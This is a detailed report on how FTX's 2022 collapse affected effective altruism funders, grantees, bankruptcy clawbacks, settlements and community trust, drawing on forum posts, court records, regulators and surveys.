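According to its *Organizational Updates* (2022), GiveWell cut its forecast in June of how much it would raise that year, including money from Open Philanthropy, from $700–800 million to $500–600 million. The cut was mainly due to lower technology share prices and cryptocurrency prices.

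On 5 July, Open Philanthropy announced that its available assets had fallen by about 40 percent since the end of 2021. It reduced its planned 2022 allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities from $500 million to $350 million. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) explains the cut with a simplified model. In the model, Open Philanthropy ranks every grant it could make over the next 50 years by the good it does per dollar, then funds them in order until the money runs out. The last grant funded sets the minimum good per dollar that a grant must do. If assets shrink, the money runs out higher up the list, so the minimum rises.

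A higher standard for grants affects some fields more than others. A charity that distributes malaria nets can spend an extra $10 million almost as effectively as the previous $10 million, so many of its possible grants are close to the cutoff, and a small rise can rule out a large amount of spending. In research on new malaria treatments, a few projects may be excellent and the next ones much worse, so a small rise doesn't change whether most of them qualify. The market fall therefore threatened global health grants most, whereas FTX's bankruptcy mainly affected longtermist ones.

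Estimates of how far Moskovitz's fortune had fallen varied widely. Forbes put the fortune at $25 billion in July 2021, and Kahn put it at $6.8 billion in November 2022. Moskovitz said that month that Bloomberg's estimate of about $11.3 billion was nearly right but left out some $3 billion already in foundations. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that public estimates of its resources were substantially too low, and that Meta was a smaller part of the portfolio than some people assumed. Berger (2024) later wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that available assets had fallen by roughly half over 2022.

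Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, so the bankruptcy did not cause these losses. But the market fall that reduced Moskovitz's wealth also caused Alameda's trading losses. When FTX's grantees needed another funder in November, Open Philanthropy, the largest, was already poorer.

The damage was far from equal, though. Open Philanthropy still recommended more in 2022 than the roughly $400 million it had recommended in 2021, and by March 2024 its assets had regained about half of what they had lost. One year also cannot show how closely the two fortunes would move together in general. The effective number can at least show how much the answer matters. If ρ is the correlation between the losses of the two large donors, and s₁ and s₂ are their shares, the formula becomes

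1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + 2ρs₁s₂)

The table applies it to the illustrative shares. The last row multiplies FTX's share by five and rescales all the shares to add up to 100 percent. The factor of five comes from a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours that FTX stock was about five times as volatile as Facebook's.

| Assumption about Open Philanthropy and FTX | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|
| Losses are independent | 2.7 |
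| Losses have a correlation of 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Losses always coincide | 1.4 |
| Losses are independent, but FTX is five times as volatile | 1.7 |

People in EA knew about the market risk. 80,000 Hours wrote in July 2021 that FTX could easily lose 80 percent of its value, and advised EA investors to prefer assets that did not move with other EA donors' holdings. MacAskill wrote in May 2022 that funding could fall a lot, "especially if FTX crashes". Lewars complained that such warnings had too little effect on forecasts of how much money EA would have. The warnings also concerned a fall in price, after which a donor might still be able to keep existing promises, and none described a donor whose payments would stop within a week.

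Open Philanthropy had made the same mistake. Berger writes that it had expected the Future Fund eventually to grant tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks, a prediction he calls very wrong in hindsight. The collapse cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for that work by more than half. Open Philanthropy usually assumes that the benefit of spending in a field grows with the logarithm of the total, so halving the total doubles the value of the next dollar. By this reasoning, while FTX still seemed wealthy, Open Philanthropy valued further grants to reduce catastrophic risks less than half as much as it did after the collapse.

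## Reports from grantees: unpaid grants, rescue funding and disrupted careers

Korbinian Kettnaker began a four-year PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had promised him $158,000, which he needed for fees of about £27,000 a year and living costs of £18,000. None of it had arrived when FTX failed. Howcroft (2023) reports in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that his college gave him until 31 January to find another funder. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

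The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, was almost unharmed. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) explains that the organisation had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier that year and had not spent most of it. ARC decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and set it aside. By 2024 it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative costs. Other supporters were happy to replace the money. ARC acknowledged that the choice was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started.

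The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, also kept operating after its Future Fund support ended. Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022) disclosed that support because the center had advertised on the site, which covers academic philosophy. In 2023 the center made headlines with a statement, signed by many leading AI researchers, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. By then Open Philanthropy was funding it.

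Anthropic did not have to return FTX's $500 million investment, because the bankruptcy estate could sell the shares to other investors. A grant leaves an estate with nothing to sell, so the estate can recover the money only from the grantee.

The smallest grants went to individuals. Elizabeth, a freelance researcher, writes in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* that she received $33,000 through a regrantor in the summer of 2022 to find and train research analysts. By November she had about $6,000 left, and she stopped the project as soon as she heard that FTX was in trouble. She says this was easy because she had savings and was used to projects starting and stopping. She later tried for months to return the remaining money, but the estate did not answer her emails. She then planned to give it to Feeding America, an American food charity, because she didn't want stolen money to advance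 the causes FTX had favoured.

In these cases, the size of the grant mattered less than what other money the grantee had. ARC had other supporters and Elizabeth had savings, but Kettnaker could not find replacement funding before his first large bill. This pattern is to be expected when grantees are exposed to the failure of the same funder.

But these grantees are a biased sample. Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with Future Fund grants above $100,000, but her article names only one recipient, Kettnaker. He had nothing to give back, so he could speak freely. Anyone who had already received money and feared being asked to repay it had a reason to keep quiet, and *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* mentions people connected with AI organisations who voiced that fear anonymously. Organisations in trouble may also have hidden it from donors and staff, whereas ARC's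 announcement reflected well on it. The public record therefore probably over-represents individuals who never got their money and organisations that coped.

The number of students affected by the collapse is also unclear. One anonymous recipient told Howcroft that hundreds had received between $10,000 and $50,000, judging by the numbers in online groups. That seems too high for the Future Fund alone, which by June had made only 119 grants below $50,000 to recipients of all kinds. The estimate could be right if many grants came later or through other organisations that FTX funded.

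### Why the losses exceeded the unpaid grants

ARC gave up the use of most of its $1.25 million grant, a loss that a count of unpaid grants would miss because ARC had already received the money. Other grantees also stopped spending FTX money they already had, either because they thought it belonged to the exchange's customers or because the estate might demand it back. A group with a year's income in the bank could suddenly be as short of usable money as one still waiting for its first payment.

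Grantees then turned to the same few remaining funders, and the largest, Open Philanthropy, had just paused most new longtermist commitments. Holden Karnofsky announced the pause in November 2022 and hoped it would last about a month. It covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the EA community. Open Philanthropy would keep its existing promises and pay what its core grantees needed to avoid costly disruption. It would also make some urgent grants, especially small ones, if they seemed very likely to meet any new funding standard. Others could still apply, but in most cases Open Philanthropy would not evaluate their proposals until the pause was over.

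Karnofsky no longer knew where to set the bar for grants. Open Philanthropy had less capital, more people were doing longtermist work, and FTX's former grantees would now compete with its usual applicants. If it had kept approving proposals at the old bar, it might have spent money that better projects would need a few weeks later. The pause was reasonable for Open Philanthropy, but it came just when Future Fund grantees most needed an answer. The pause took up about half the time available to a student with Kettnaker's deadline.

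The pause ended around the turn of the year. In Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, published in January 2023, Karnofsky explains how he and his colleagues set the new bar:

1. They ranked nearly all the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX-related funders, and divided the list into tiers.
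2. They estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist capital had to last 20 to 50 years.
3. They compared that budget with the cost of funding each tier. They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and fifth-tier grants under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate.

About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants from those 18 months, by dollar value, would have ranked in the top four tiers, and about 70 percent in the top five. Karnofsky's best estimate was that 55 percent would have qualified for funding.

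Grants making up nearly half of the money Open Philanthropy had recently awarded would thus have failed its new standard, which also applied to groups that had never dealt with FTX. Harm to those groups counts as contagion from FTX, but FTX was only one of Karnofsky's reasons for raising the bar, and he did not estimate how much each contributed. He expected Open Philanthropy's total longtermist funding to stay flat or grow, so applicants who missed out would mostly lose to stronger applicants rather than because of a budget cut. Karnofsky also expected to end more grants than usual, though generally with enough notice for organisations to plan.

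After the collapse, EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds that was legally part of Effective Ventures, also became slower to decide on applications and pay grants. In September, one of its funds had approved a grant to High Impact Engineers, an EA group for engineers. A member of the group reports in *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking*, a forum discussion from December 2022, that Effective Ventures had paused the payment three weeks earlier. The group had since signed a grant agreement but was still waiting for the money. Another participant had applied for a job with a city EA group, which then suspended hiring because of its funding. The head of EA Funds replied that it was still paying grants, but more slowly than usual, especially large ones. The delay was most likely because Effective Ventures had itself taken FTX money and did not yet know how much it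 might have to repay.

### Emergency funding

Three funders offered help within weeks, and two of them designed programmes specifically for people who had lost Future Fund money.

| Funder | Who could apply | Money available or granted |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or longtermist community building | $753,162 for individuals' career transitions, plus grants to organisations |
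| Nonlinear | Future Fund grantees who needed a small sum to bridge a gap | Less than $10,000 each, from a small budget |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Charities and projects housed by charities, with or without FTX grants | About $10 million for rapid grants, up from about $4 million |

Open Philanthropy invited applications from FTX Future Fund grantees who had never received their money, and from those who wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It also considered less direct losses, such as an expected grant from an organisation the fund was supposed to finance. Applicants had to meet Open Philanthropy's usual standard, which was about to rise, although staff promised to take into account the value of stability. They warned that a sizeable fraction of applications might fail. One reader had suggested insuring grantees against having to repay FTX money, as a cheap way to let them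 keep working, but staff declined. Another reader replied that insurance could backfire, since the estate would be more likely to sue a grantee backed by a rich funder.

Open Philanthropy also invited other large donors to help. Its staff explained on a forum that anyone with at least $100,000 to give could contribute to the programme or ask to see particular kinds of applications. A contribution to the programme largely replaced money that Open Philanthropy would have spent anyway, while a donor who read applications could fund a project that Open Philanthropy had rejected.

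Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, offered the quickest help, with a form that took less than ten minutes. It had received $250,000 from the Future Fund but promised not to use FTX money for the rescue grants, which came from its staff's savings and from people who were earning to give. At Kettnaker's annual costs of about $56,000, the maximum grant would have lasted about two months.

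The Survival and Flourishing Fund had more money. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, the early backer of Alameda. About 20 volunteers could each approve grants from their own budgets, outside the fund's usual twice-yearly rounds. The fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* mentions "numerous emails" from organisations that wanted money quickly. Tallinn doubled the volunteers' budgets in response. But a commenter on *SFF is doubling speculation (rapid) grant budgets* took this to mean that he was bringing forward money from the next regular round rather than adding to the total. If so, the increase helped organisations pay salaries that winter but left less for applicants a few months later. The full $10 million was only about a sixteenth of what the Future Fund had committed by September, and charities with no FTX grants could apply for it too.

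Individuals had fewer options than organisations because the Survival and Flourishing Fund could pay only charities and Nonlinear's grants were small. This made the $753,162 that Open Philanthropy gave for career transitions important. It equalled more than a third of the Future Fund's grants below $50,000, which had totalled roughly $2 million in June, but it would have covered only about 13 students with Kettnaker's costs for one year.

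People disagreed about whether the remaining funders should replace whatever FTX had promised. In the discussion of Karnofsky's November post, one person urged Open Philanthropy to spend much more on longtermist work for about a year. Another replied that FTX's approval didn't prove a project was worth funding, and proposed three-month exit grants to help people move on. The disagreement was largely about whether these projects would later find permanent funders. If they did, a year of support would preserve staff and knowledge that are hard to rebuild. If they didn't, it would only postpone the closures and use up money that stronger projects needed.

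A third commenter pointed out that much of the work of assessing the projects was already done, so Open Philanthropy could ask the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about and start with those. This would have saved weeks, but it would again have relied on the judgment of the people who had chosen the grants. Their mistake about their donor is weak evidence that they were also wrong about the projects.

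### The funding overhang and career advice

Some of the people who needed rescue funding had entered grant-funded work when EA seemed to have more money than it could use. Members called this a funding overhang, meaning that the money committed to EA was growing faster than the number of people able to use it well. If donors already have more than they can spend well, another trader's donations add little, and a capable researcher or founder is worth more. This claim was about the next person to choose a career at that level of funding, and it did not imply that donations were useless or that the money would last.

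People often dropped these qualifications when they repeated the claim. Jack Lewars of One for the World heard people say that EA was overfunded, that earning to give was no longer a high-impact career, and that people in charity jobs did more good by spending money on themselves than by donating it. At a London EA conference in 2021, several people who were earning to give told him they felt completely undervalued. One of them sat on the boards of several EA organisations but had at first been refused a place at the conference. Lewars had an interest in the matter because his charity depended on people wanting to donate, but he described the original reasoning fairly and accepted that the claims might have been true when people made them.

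EA's funding overhang was fragile. At a 5 percent annual return, the $46.1 billion that 80,000 Hours had estimated in 2021 would earn about $2.3 billion a year, more than twice what EA donors gave in 2022. Without FTX's part and half of Moskovitz and Tuna's, about $18 billion is left, which would earn about $0.9 billion a year, roughly what donors were giving. These figures are crude, and smaller donors' investments had probably fallen too, but they suggest that within about a year and a half, EA went from a fortune whose returns far exceeded its spending to one whose returns could barely cover it.

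Open Philanthropy estimated that donations to reduce catastrophic risks were worth more than twice as much after FTX failed as before. Someone who gave up a high salary in the spring of 2022 had therefore stopped donating just before donations became much more valuable.

The advice also made the community's finances more correlated. The salary of a software engineer who earns to give does not depend on crypto prices or on any large donor. If the engineer leaves to do AI safety research on a Future Fund grant, EA loses a small independent donor and has one more person who relies on its largest donors. Each such move could be a good decision for the person making it, but together they would leave fewer people able to help when a large donor failed. Nonlinear's emergency fund relied partly on people who had kept earning.

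Elizabeth describes an acquaintance who left a job and moved to another country because she assumed FTX's money would always be there. After the collapse, she had to pay to move back and re-establish her life. Elizabeth thinks the decision would have been bad even without the fraud, but that the woman should be able to count those costs as money already spent and not have to return it. The overhang claim encouraged this kind of confidence, and the Future Fund had explicitly offered to pay professionals to change fields. But a few personal stories cannot establish how many people moved because of career advice, and others would have taken an attractive grant regardless of what they had heard about EA's finances.

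### Recovery from 2023 to 2025

The AI safety field did not shrink for long, judging by its largest funder's response. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had helped some of the organisations affected by the "sizable funding gap" the Future Fund had left. Its staff had found strong projects in all of its work on catastrophic risks through the call for former FTX grantees. It aimed to double its spending in this area, which includes AI safety, over the next few years if it could find good enough projects.

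Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing catastrophic risks hardly increased in 2023, and it spent the year mainly on hiring the people it would need to make more of them. That autumn, it advertised more than 20 jobs in this area, with applications due by 27 November. It also invited proposals for research on how to test AI agents built on language models and how to forecast the effects of such models. These were good opportunities for someone entering the field at the end of 2023, but they came about a year after FTX's grantees had lost their income, and Kettnaker had had less than three months to find another funder.

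It is hard to say how much of the recovery was a response to the loss of FTX. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and public interest in AI grew quickly. Open Philanthropy's grantees contributed to the British government's AI Safety Summit and to an American executive order on AI, both in 2023. The AI safety field would probably have grown much more slowly without this attention, so its growth doesn't show that it could recover as easily from losing another major funder in an ordinary year.

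Demand for money was rising too. Open Philanthropy estimated that the number of catastrophic-risk projects that met its bar for funding had been growing by around 50 percent a year, though early signs suggested that growth was slowing. At that rate the number would double in about 20 months, so even doubling the budget over that time might not make grants easier to get. Open Philanthropy also kept the higher bar it had set after the collapse, partly to avoid what it called the "rashness and profligacy" of the FTX period. A researcher whose project had narrowly qualified in early 2022 might therefore fail to get a grant in 2024, even though the field was larger.

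Grantees also remained exposed to decisions by the same donors. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, later announced that it was leaving a handful of smaller areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving, and that it no longer planned to enter new ones in the near term. It generally planned to keep increasing its grants in its other existing fields. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the unwelcome surprise. Their funder was still solvent and had told them directly, so they were in a far better position than FTX's grantees, but they too had to find new support at the same time as others in their field.

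By November 2025, three years after FTX failed, the argument that EA had too little money had replaced the argument that it had too much, at least in AI safety. In that month's newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025) highlighted an article by its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its director of partnerships on why AI safety and security work needed more philanthropic funding.

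## Court and regulatory records: claims on money already spent

Grantees who received FTX money before the collapse could still have to return it through a clawback under American bankruptcy law. Without clawbacks, the owners of a failing company could give its assets to their friends and leave the creditors with nothing. But the law also applies to recipients who suspected nothing, even if they have already spent the money.

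### How an estate reclaims a gift

Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, which for FTX meant payments since 11 November 2020. The estate can cancel a payment if the company made it with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors, which lawyers call actual fraud. It can also cancel a payment for constructive fraud, which requires no intent to harm, if the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent at the time or became insolvent as a result.

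Constructive fraud is usually easier to prove than intentional fraud. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* explains that an estate must prove intent to defraud by "clear and convincing evidence", but only has to show that the company was more likely than not insolvent. Almost by definition, a donor gets nothing of equivalent value in return for a gift, so the estate mainly had to prove that FTX was insolvent.

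Suppose FTX, while insolvent, paid $1 million for computers and gave another $1 million to a charity. FTX received computers worth what it paid, so its creditors lost nothing and the supplier can keep the money. The gift left the creditors $1 million worse off. Even a recipient who acted in good faith may keep a payment only to the extent that it gave value in exchange, so the charity could have to return the gift.

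Within days of the bankruptcy, Molly, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, published *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), a guide for grantees. Readers debated whether a grantee's work could count as value. One objected that charitable work restored no money to FTX, and another replied that it might have improved the company's reputation.

Congress exempted some charitable gifts from claims of constructive fraud, generally up to 15 percent of the donor's gross income for the year. But the exemption covers only gifts by individuals, so it did not help charities that received money from FTX's companies. It also does not protect against claims of actual fraud.

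Molly also warned of a separate kind of claim, for payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which is meant to stop failing companies from paying favoured creditors ahead of the rest. She expected the estate to ask for this money back, but one commenter had spoken to lawyers who thought such claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees.

The estate can also pursue people who received the money from the first recipient. Under the US Code's *Liability of transferee of avoided transfer* (2010), these later recipients can keep it if they gave value, acted in good faith and did not know that the original payment was open to challenge. A charity's employees can therefore keep their salaries, since they gave work in exchange, but a student on a scholarship has a weaker defence.

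Because employees and suppliers have this protection, a charity can be left owing a grant it has already spent. Suppose a charity has $300,000 in savings from other donors and receives $1 million from FTX in March 2022. By November it has spent $800,000 of the grant on salaries and rent, so it has $500,000 in the bank and no debts. If the estate then establishes a claim to the full $1 million, the charity owes twice what it has and cannot recover the $800,000 from its staff or landlord. Even a settlement for half the grant would take all its money, including the $300,000 it would still have if it had never received the grant.

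A commenter on *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* thought that repayment would hurt charities less than individuals. If a cancer charity spends a fraudster's $500,000 on research and later repays it, it has still funded $500,000 of the research it exists to fund. This argument holds if the charity would have paid for much the same research anyway and has money left to continue, but not for a young organisation that hired people only because of the grant and closes when the estate demands the money back.

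### What the estate recovered from charities

The most complete public account comes from the FTX Examiner (2024), whom the bankruptcy court appointed to review the estate's investigations. The estate's lawyers gave him a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. By the spring of 2024, they had contacted over 300 non-profits, which had together received more than $200 million, and had recovered about $70 million from over 50 of them without going to court.

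Effective Ventures (EV) repaid all the money it had received from FTX in 2022. Zachary Robinson of EV announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that its British and American charities had together paid $26,786,503. Cameron (2023) reported in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* that the American charity's share was about $22.5 million. Most of that had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. The examiner's $70 million presumably includes EV's payments, which would make up nearly two-fifths of it.

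The settlement left out some of the money FTX had given, which makes settling for the full amount look like less of a poor bargain. In a forum discussion started by Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter who had read the filing noted that the estate had dropped its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. He guessed that EV had no workable defence for the 2022 money but a good one for the older payments. The 2018 payments were more than four years old when FTX failed, and four years is a common time limit for such claims under the state laws that an estate can also use. It would also have been harder to prove that Alameda was already insolvent in 2018.

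The claim threatened EV projects that had received little from FTX, because they belonged to the same legal entities as the Centre for Effective Altruism. These projects included 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. A debt arising from the Centre's grant could have spread to them by consuming money that donors had given for their work. Robinson said that new donations would not pay for the settlement, because the money had either come from FTX or went to the estate with the original donor's knowledge and support. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost, but EV did not name the donor. Robinson's announcement also said that EV's projects would become independent organisations.

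ARC decided in 2022 to return its $1.25 million grant, but said it might change its mind if FTX's customers unexpectedly recovered everything. It did return the money, although by 2024 the estate expected to pay customers' claims in full at November 2022 prices.

Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety in 2022. In October 2023 the estate asked the court for permission to demand documents about the payments. The filing, quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), stated that the center had refused to account for the money voluntarily and that a phone call and emails had not resolved the matter. The request was for information, so it does not show that the center owed or repaid anything.

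Organisations outside EA faced the same demands. Stanford University promised to return more than $5.5 million in donations, most of it given for pandemic research, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation agreed to pay about $8 million, judging by the totals in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024).

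### Claims against individuals

The estate's best-known suits against individuals targeted people close to Bankman-Fried. One named Bankman-Fried, Nick Beckstead and Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former FTX Foundation employee. According to the FTX Examiner, it alleged that the foundation and Latona, a supposed non-profit in the Bahamas, had used over $71 million from FTX and Alameda accounts to invest in and donate to life-science companies. The estate also alleged that the three men wanted to profit from the investments. By May 2024 it had settled with everyone except Bankman-Fried, so no court had ruled on the allegations against Beckstead and Rheingans-Yoo.

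A second suit sought $10 million and a $16.4 million property from Bankman-Fried's parents, Joseph Bankman and Barbara Fried. It alleged that Bankman had directed the gifts to Stanford, his employer, partly to win favour there. The case was still pending in May 2024.

Neither suit resembles a claim against a student or researcher who spent a modest grant as intended. The estate's lawyers started with the largest donations and worked down, concluding that pursuing the smallest would probably cost more than it recovered. The Future Fund's 119 grants below $50,000 averaged about $17,000 as of June 2022, and legal fees could easily use up that amount.

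Demanding repayment by letter costs much less than suing. Molly wrote in *FTX Examiner Report* that many grantees with less than $50,000 had received such letters. She did not know the smallest donation the estate would try to recover, and no public count shows how many small grantees received letters or paid. Elizabeth, the freelance researcher whose two grants totalled $33,000, received one email purportedly from the estate. She took it for a scam, ignored it and heard nothing more.

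For most grantees, the threat of a claim ended in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy. Molly (2025), in *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*, explained that the estate had apparently not extended the deadline for filing claims. A letter did not extend it, so recipients in the United States were probably safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had agreed to give it more time. A grantee in New Zealand noted that the limit there was six years, although he doubted that the estate would hire local lawyers over a small grant.

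Small grantees thus seem to have suffered more from uncertainty than from having to repay grants. For two years, a cautious person with $20,000 of FTX money had reason to leave it in the bank. Molly also told her readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see anything they posted, which helps explain why so few grantees described their situation in public.

### The Charity Commission's inquiry

EV's British charity reported the collapse to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, on 19 November 2022. A month later, the regulator opened a formal inquiry into whether the charity's assets were at risk, whether its trustees were protecting them, and how the trustees handled conflicts of interest and relationships with funders. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry*, published on 22 May 2024, concluded that the trustees had "acted diligently and quickly" after FTX failed.

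The British charity still held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money when it reported the collapse. The trustees set this aside and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency, so that they would not be guilty of money laundering if the money proved to be the proceeds of crime. They later paid the estate $4,246,503, roughly what they had set aside. The charity was therefore in a much easier position than the one in the example above, which had spent most of its grant.

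Two trustees had links to the donor, one as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Commission does not name them, but the descriptions fit Beckstead and MacAskill. It found that people could not always tell whether the two were acting for the charity or for the foundation. After the collapse, the board excluded them from decisions about FTX, so the charity had to manage the crisis without the trustees who knew the donor best. Both resigned during the inquiry.

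The Commission found no evidence that the charity had failed to manage a conflict of interest over FTX's grants, or that any trustee had acted against its interests. But its safeguards were weak. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before the collapse. Trustees and staff had no formal training in recognising conflicts. The charity also had not followed its own financial policies or reviewed them regularly as its income grew.

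Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report and said that the inquiry had found "no wrongdoing". That is a fair summary, but the inquiry dealt mainly with the trustees' response and the charity's internal controls, and did not consider whether anyone should have detected the fraud. It also covered only the British charity, which had received about 16 percent of the money that EV repaid.

### The Anthropic shares and the repayment of customers

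Recovered donations supplied little of the money for repaying FTX's customers. By spring 2024, the estate had recovered $70 million from non-profits, less than 1 percent of the roughly $8 billion that customers had lost. The estate's lawyers found far more in cryptocurrency that FTX owned but outside parties held, worth about $3.5 billion at the time of the bankruptcy.

FTX's stake in Anthropic also brought in much more than the donations did. The estate sold about two-thirds of the shares in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest soon afterwards for about $450 million. The total of about $1.3 billion was more than two and a half times what FTX had paid in 2022, and the profit was about five times the total the Future Fund had committed. The estate could have made much more by waiting, since Anthropic's value has risen many times over. Anthropic shares have also become an important source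 of money for AI safety. But the estate's duty was to repay creditors, and keeping the shares would have put their money at risk again.

In October 2024, a judge approved a plan that would pay 98 percent of creditors 118 percent of their claims in cash, CoinGape reports. The plan valued claims at prices from the date of the bankruptcy, so a customer with one bitcoin at FTX had a claim for about $17,000 and would receive about $20,000. By the time Elizabeth wrote about her grants in 2025, bitcoin had risen about sixfold, and that payment would have bought about a fifth of a bitcoin. Customers who had kept dollars at FTX did much better, because the extra 18 percent more than made up for inflation.

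Valuing claims as of the bankruptcy date is justified because it treats all creditors alike and because FTX no longer had most of the bitcoin shown in its customers' accounts. But customers still lost out despite a payment of 118 percent. FTX had exposed the assets they deposited for safekeeping to Alameda's risks without their consent, and they then went more than two years without their money. If cryptocurrencies and AI shares had fallen after 2022 instead of rising, customers would have recovered much less, even though FTX's executives would have done the same things.

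The repayment did not bring back the grants either. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had expected to donate the value of their FTX shares, which the bankruptcy wiped out. When the estate's investments rose in value, the gains went to its creditors. Molly had explained in 2022 that grantees with a binding promise of money might also qualify as creditors. But the FTX Foundation was not one of the bankrupt companies. In April 2023 the estate recovered $10 million from the foundation's bank accounts, which left less for anyone with a claim against the foundation. Even a successful claim against the estate would have paid out too late for someone like Kettnaker, who had left Cambridge two years before the first payments to customers under the plan went out in February 2025.

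## Surveys and activity data: trust, donations and recruitment after the collapse

A loss of trust could affect more organizations than the FTX estate's claims. Giving What We Can had received little money from FTX but was publicly linked to Bankman-Fried. Eight months before the collapse, the University of Oxford (2022) listed him first among the charity's significant pledgers and said he had promised to give away most of a fortune then estimated at $20 billion.

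Surveys and records of pledges, donations and readership show how far people drew back from EA after FTX failed, but give much less information about why.

### Members' views in December 2022

The fullest evidence on members comes from *FTX Community Response Survey Results* by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that regularly surveys the EA community. Its 2022 survey was already running when FTX failed, and in December it worked with CEA to add questions about the collapse. Of the 3,567 people who completed the main survey, 1,012 answered the new section. Another 300, who had finished the main survey earlier, answered through a separate link, for a total of 1,312.

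Respondents rated their current satisfaction with the EA community on a 10-point scale, then rated how satisfied they remembered being at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points and the median from 8 to 7. Among the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43 percent reported a fall, 53 percent no change and 4 percent a rise. Two-thirds of those who reported a fall had dropped by one point. The main survey allowed a comparison that did not rely on memory, because some people answered it before the collapse and others after. Satisfaction was lower among those who answered after, for both highly engaged and less engaged members. Summaries of the survey usually give the overall fall as 0.5 to 1 point.

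About 31 percent of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders. The question excluded employees of FTX and Alameda, so the figure does not simply measure anger at Bankman-Fried. The collapse had given 58 percent new concerns about EA's central organisations, 55 percent about the community and its norms, and only 25 percent about EA's principles. Large majorities still tended to trust Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and CEA, with CEA trusted least. According to *Announcing FTX Community Response Survey*, a few CEA employees would see the raw answers, which may have made some of CEA's critics less frank.

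Thirty-eight percent agreed that they were less likely to associate with EA "publicly". Someone could agree with that and still donate, attend events and work at an EA charity. But EA recruits many people through friends and colleagues, so members who keep quiet about it can slow its growth without leaving.

Rethink Priorities acknowledged that the sample might be skewed in either direction, because people upset by the collapse might have been more eager to respond or might already have left the community. The survey also over-represents committed members, as it does every year.

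### Later surveys of members

The same researchers ran a smaller survey between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024 and published the results in March 2024. It had 398 respondents, most of whom had agreed in an earlier survey to receive follow-ups. Their average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 among people who had answered after the collapse in 2022.

The researchers also asked people to recall how satisfied they had been shortly after the collapse. Respondents whose earlier answers the researchers could trace recalled an average rating of 6.9, but had given an average of 7.4 at the time. They may have been remembering a low point some months later, when more about the scandal had come out. This half-point gap is about as large as the 0.54-point fall in the 2022 survey, which also relied on memory, so the 0.54 figure is less exact than it looks. It is more certain that satisfaction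 fell, because answers to the main survey before and after the collapse also show a decline.

A year after the collapse, 31 percent of respondents had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, and 15 percent had stopped promoting it for a time. Only 6 percent had stopped promoting it permanently, and fewer than 3 percent had stopped donating. Engagement had fallen on balance, with 39 percent less engaged than a year before and 29 percent more engaged. These figures probably understate the withdrawal, since people who had left were unlikely to see the survey.

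By then, other complaints were more common than FTX. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 22 percent named the way EA sets priorities among causes as a very important reason, 20 percent named its leadership, and 13 percent named FTX. Some complaints about leadership may have stemmed from FTX, so the 13 percent may understate its influence.

In the full survey for 2024, average satisfaction was 7.11, close to the averages of 7.26 in 2020 and 7.16 in 2022, although the 2022 figure combines answers from before and after the collapse. The membership had also changed, and new arrivals can raise the average even if nobody who lost trust has regained it. People who first got involved in 2024 averaged 7.55, while those who joined before 2010 averaged 6.25.

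### Students and the general public

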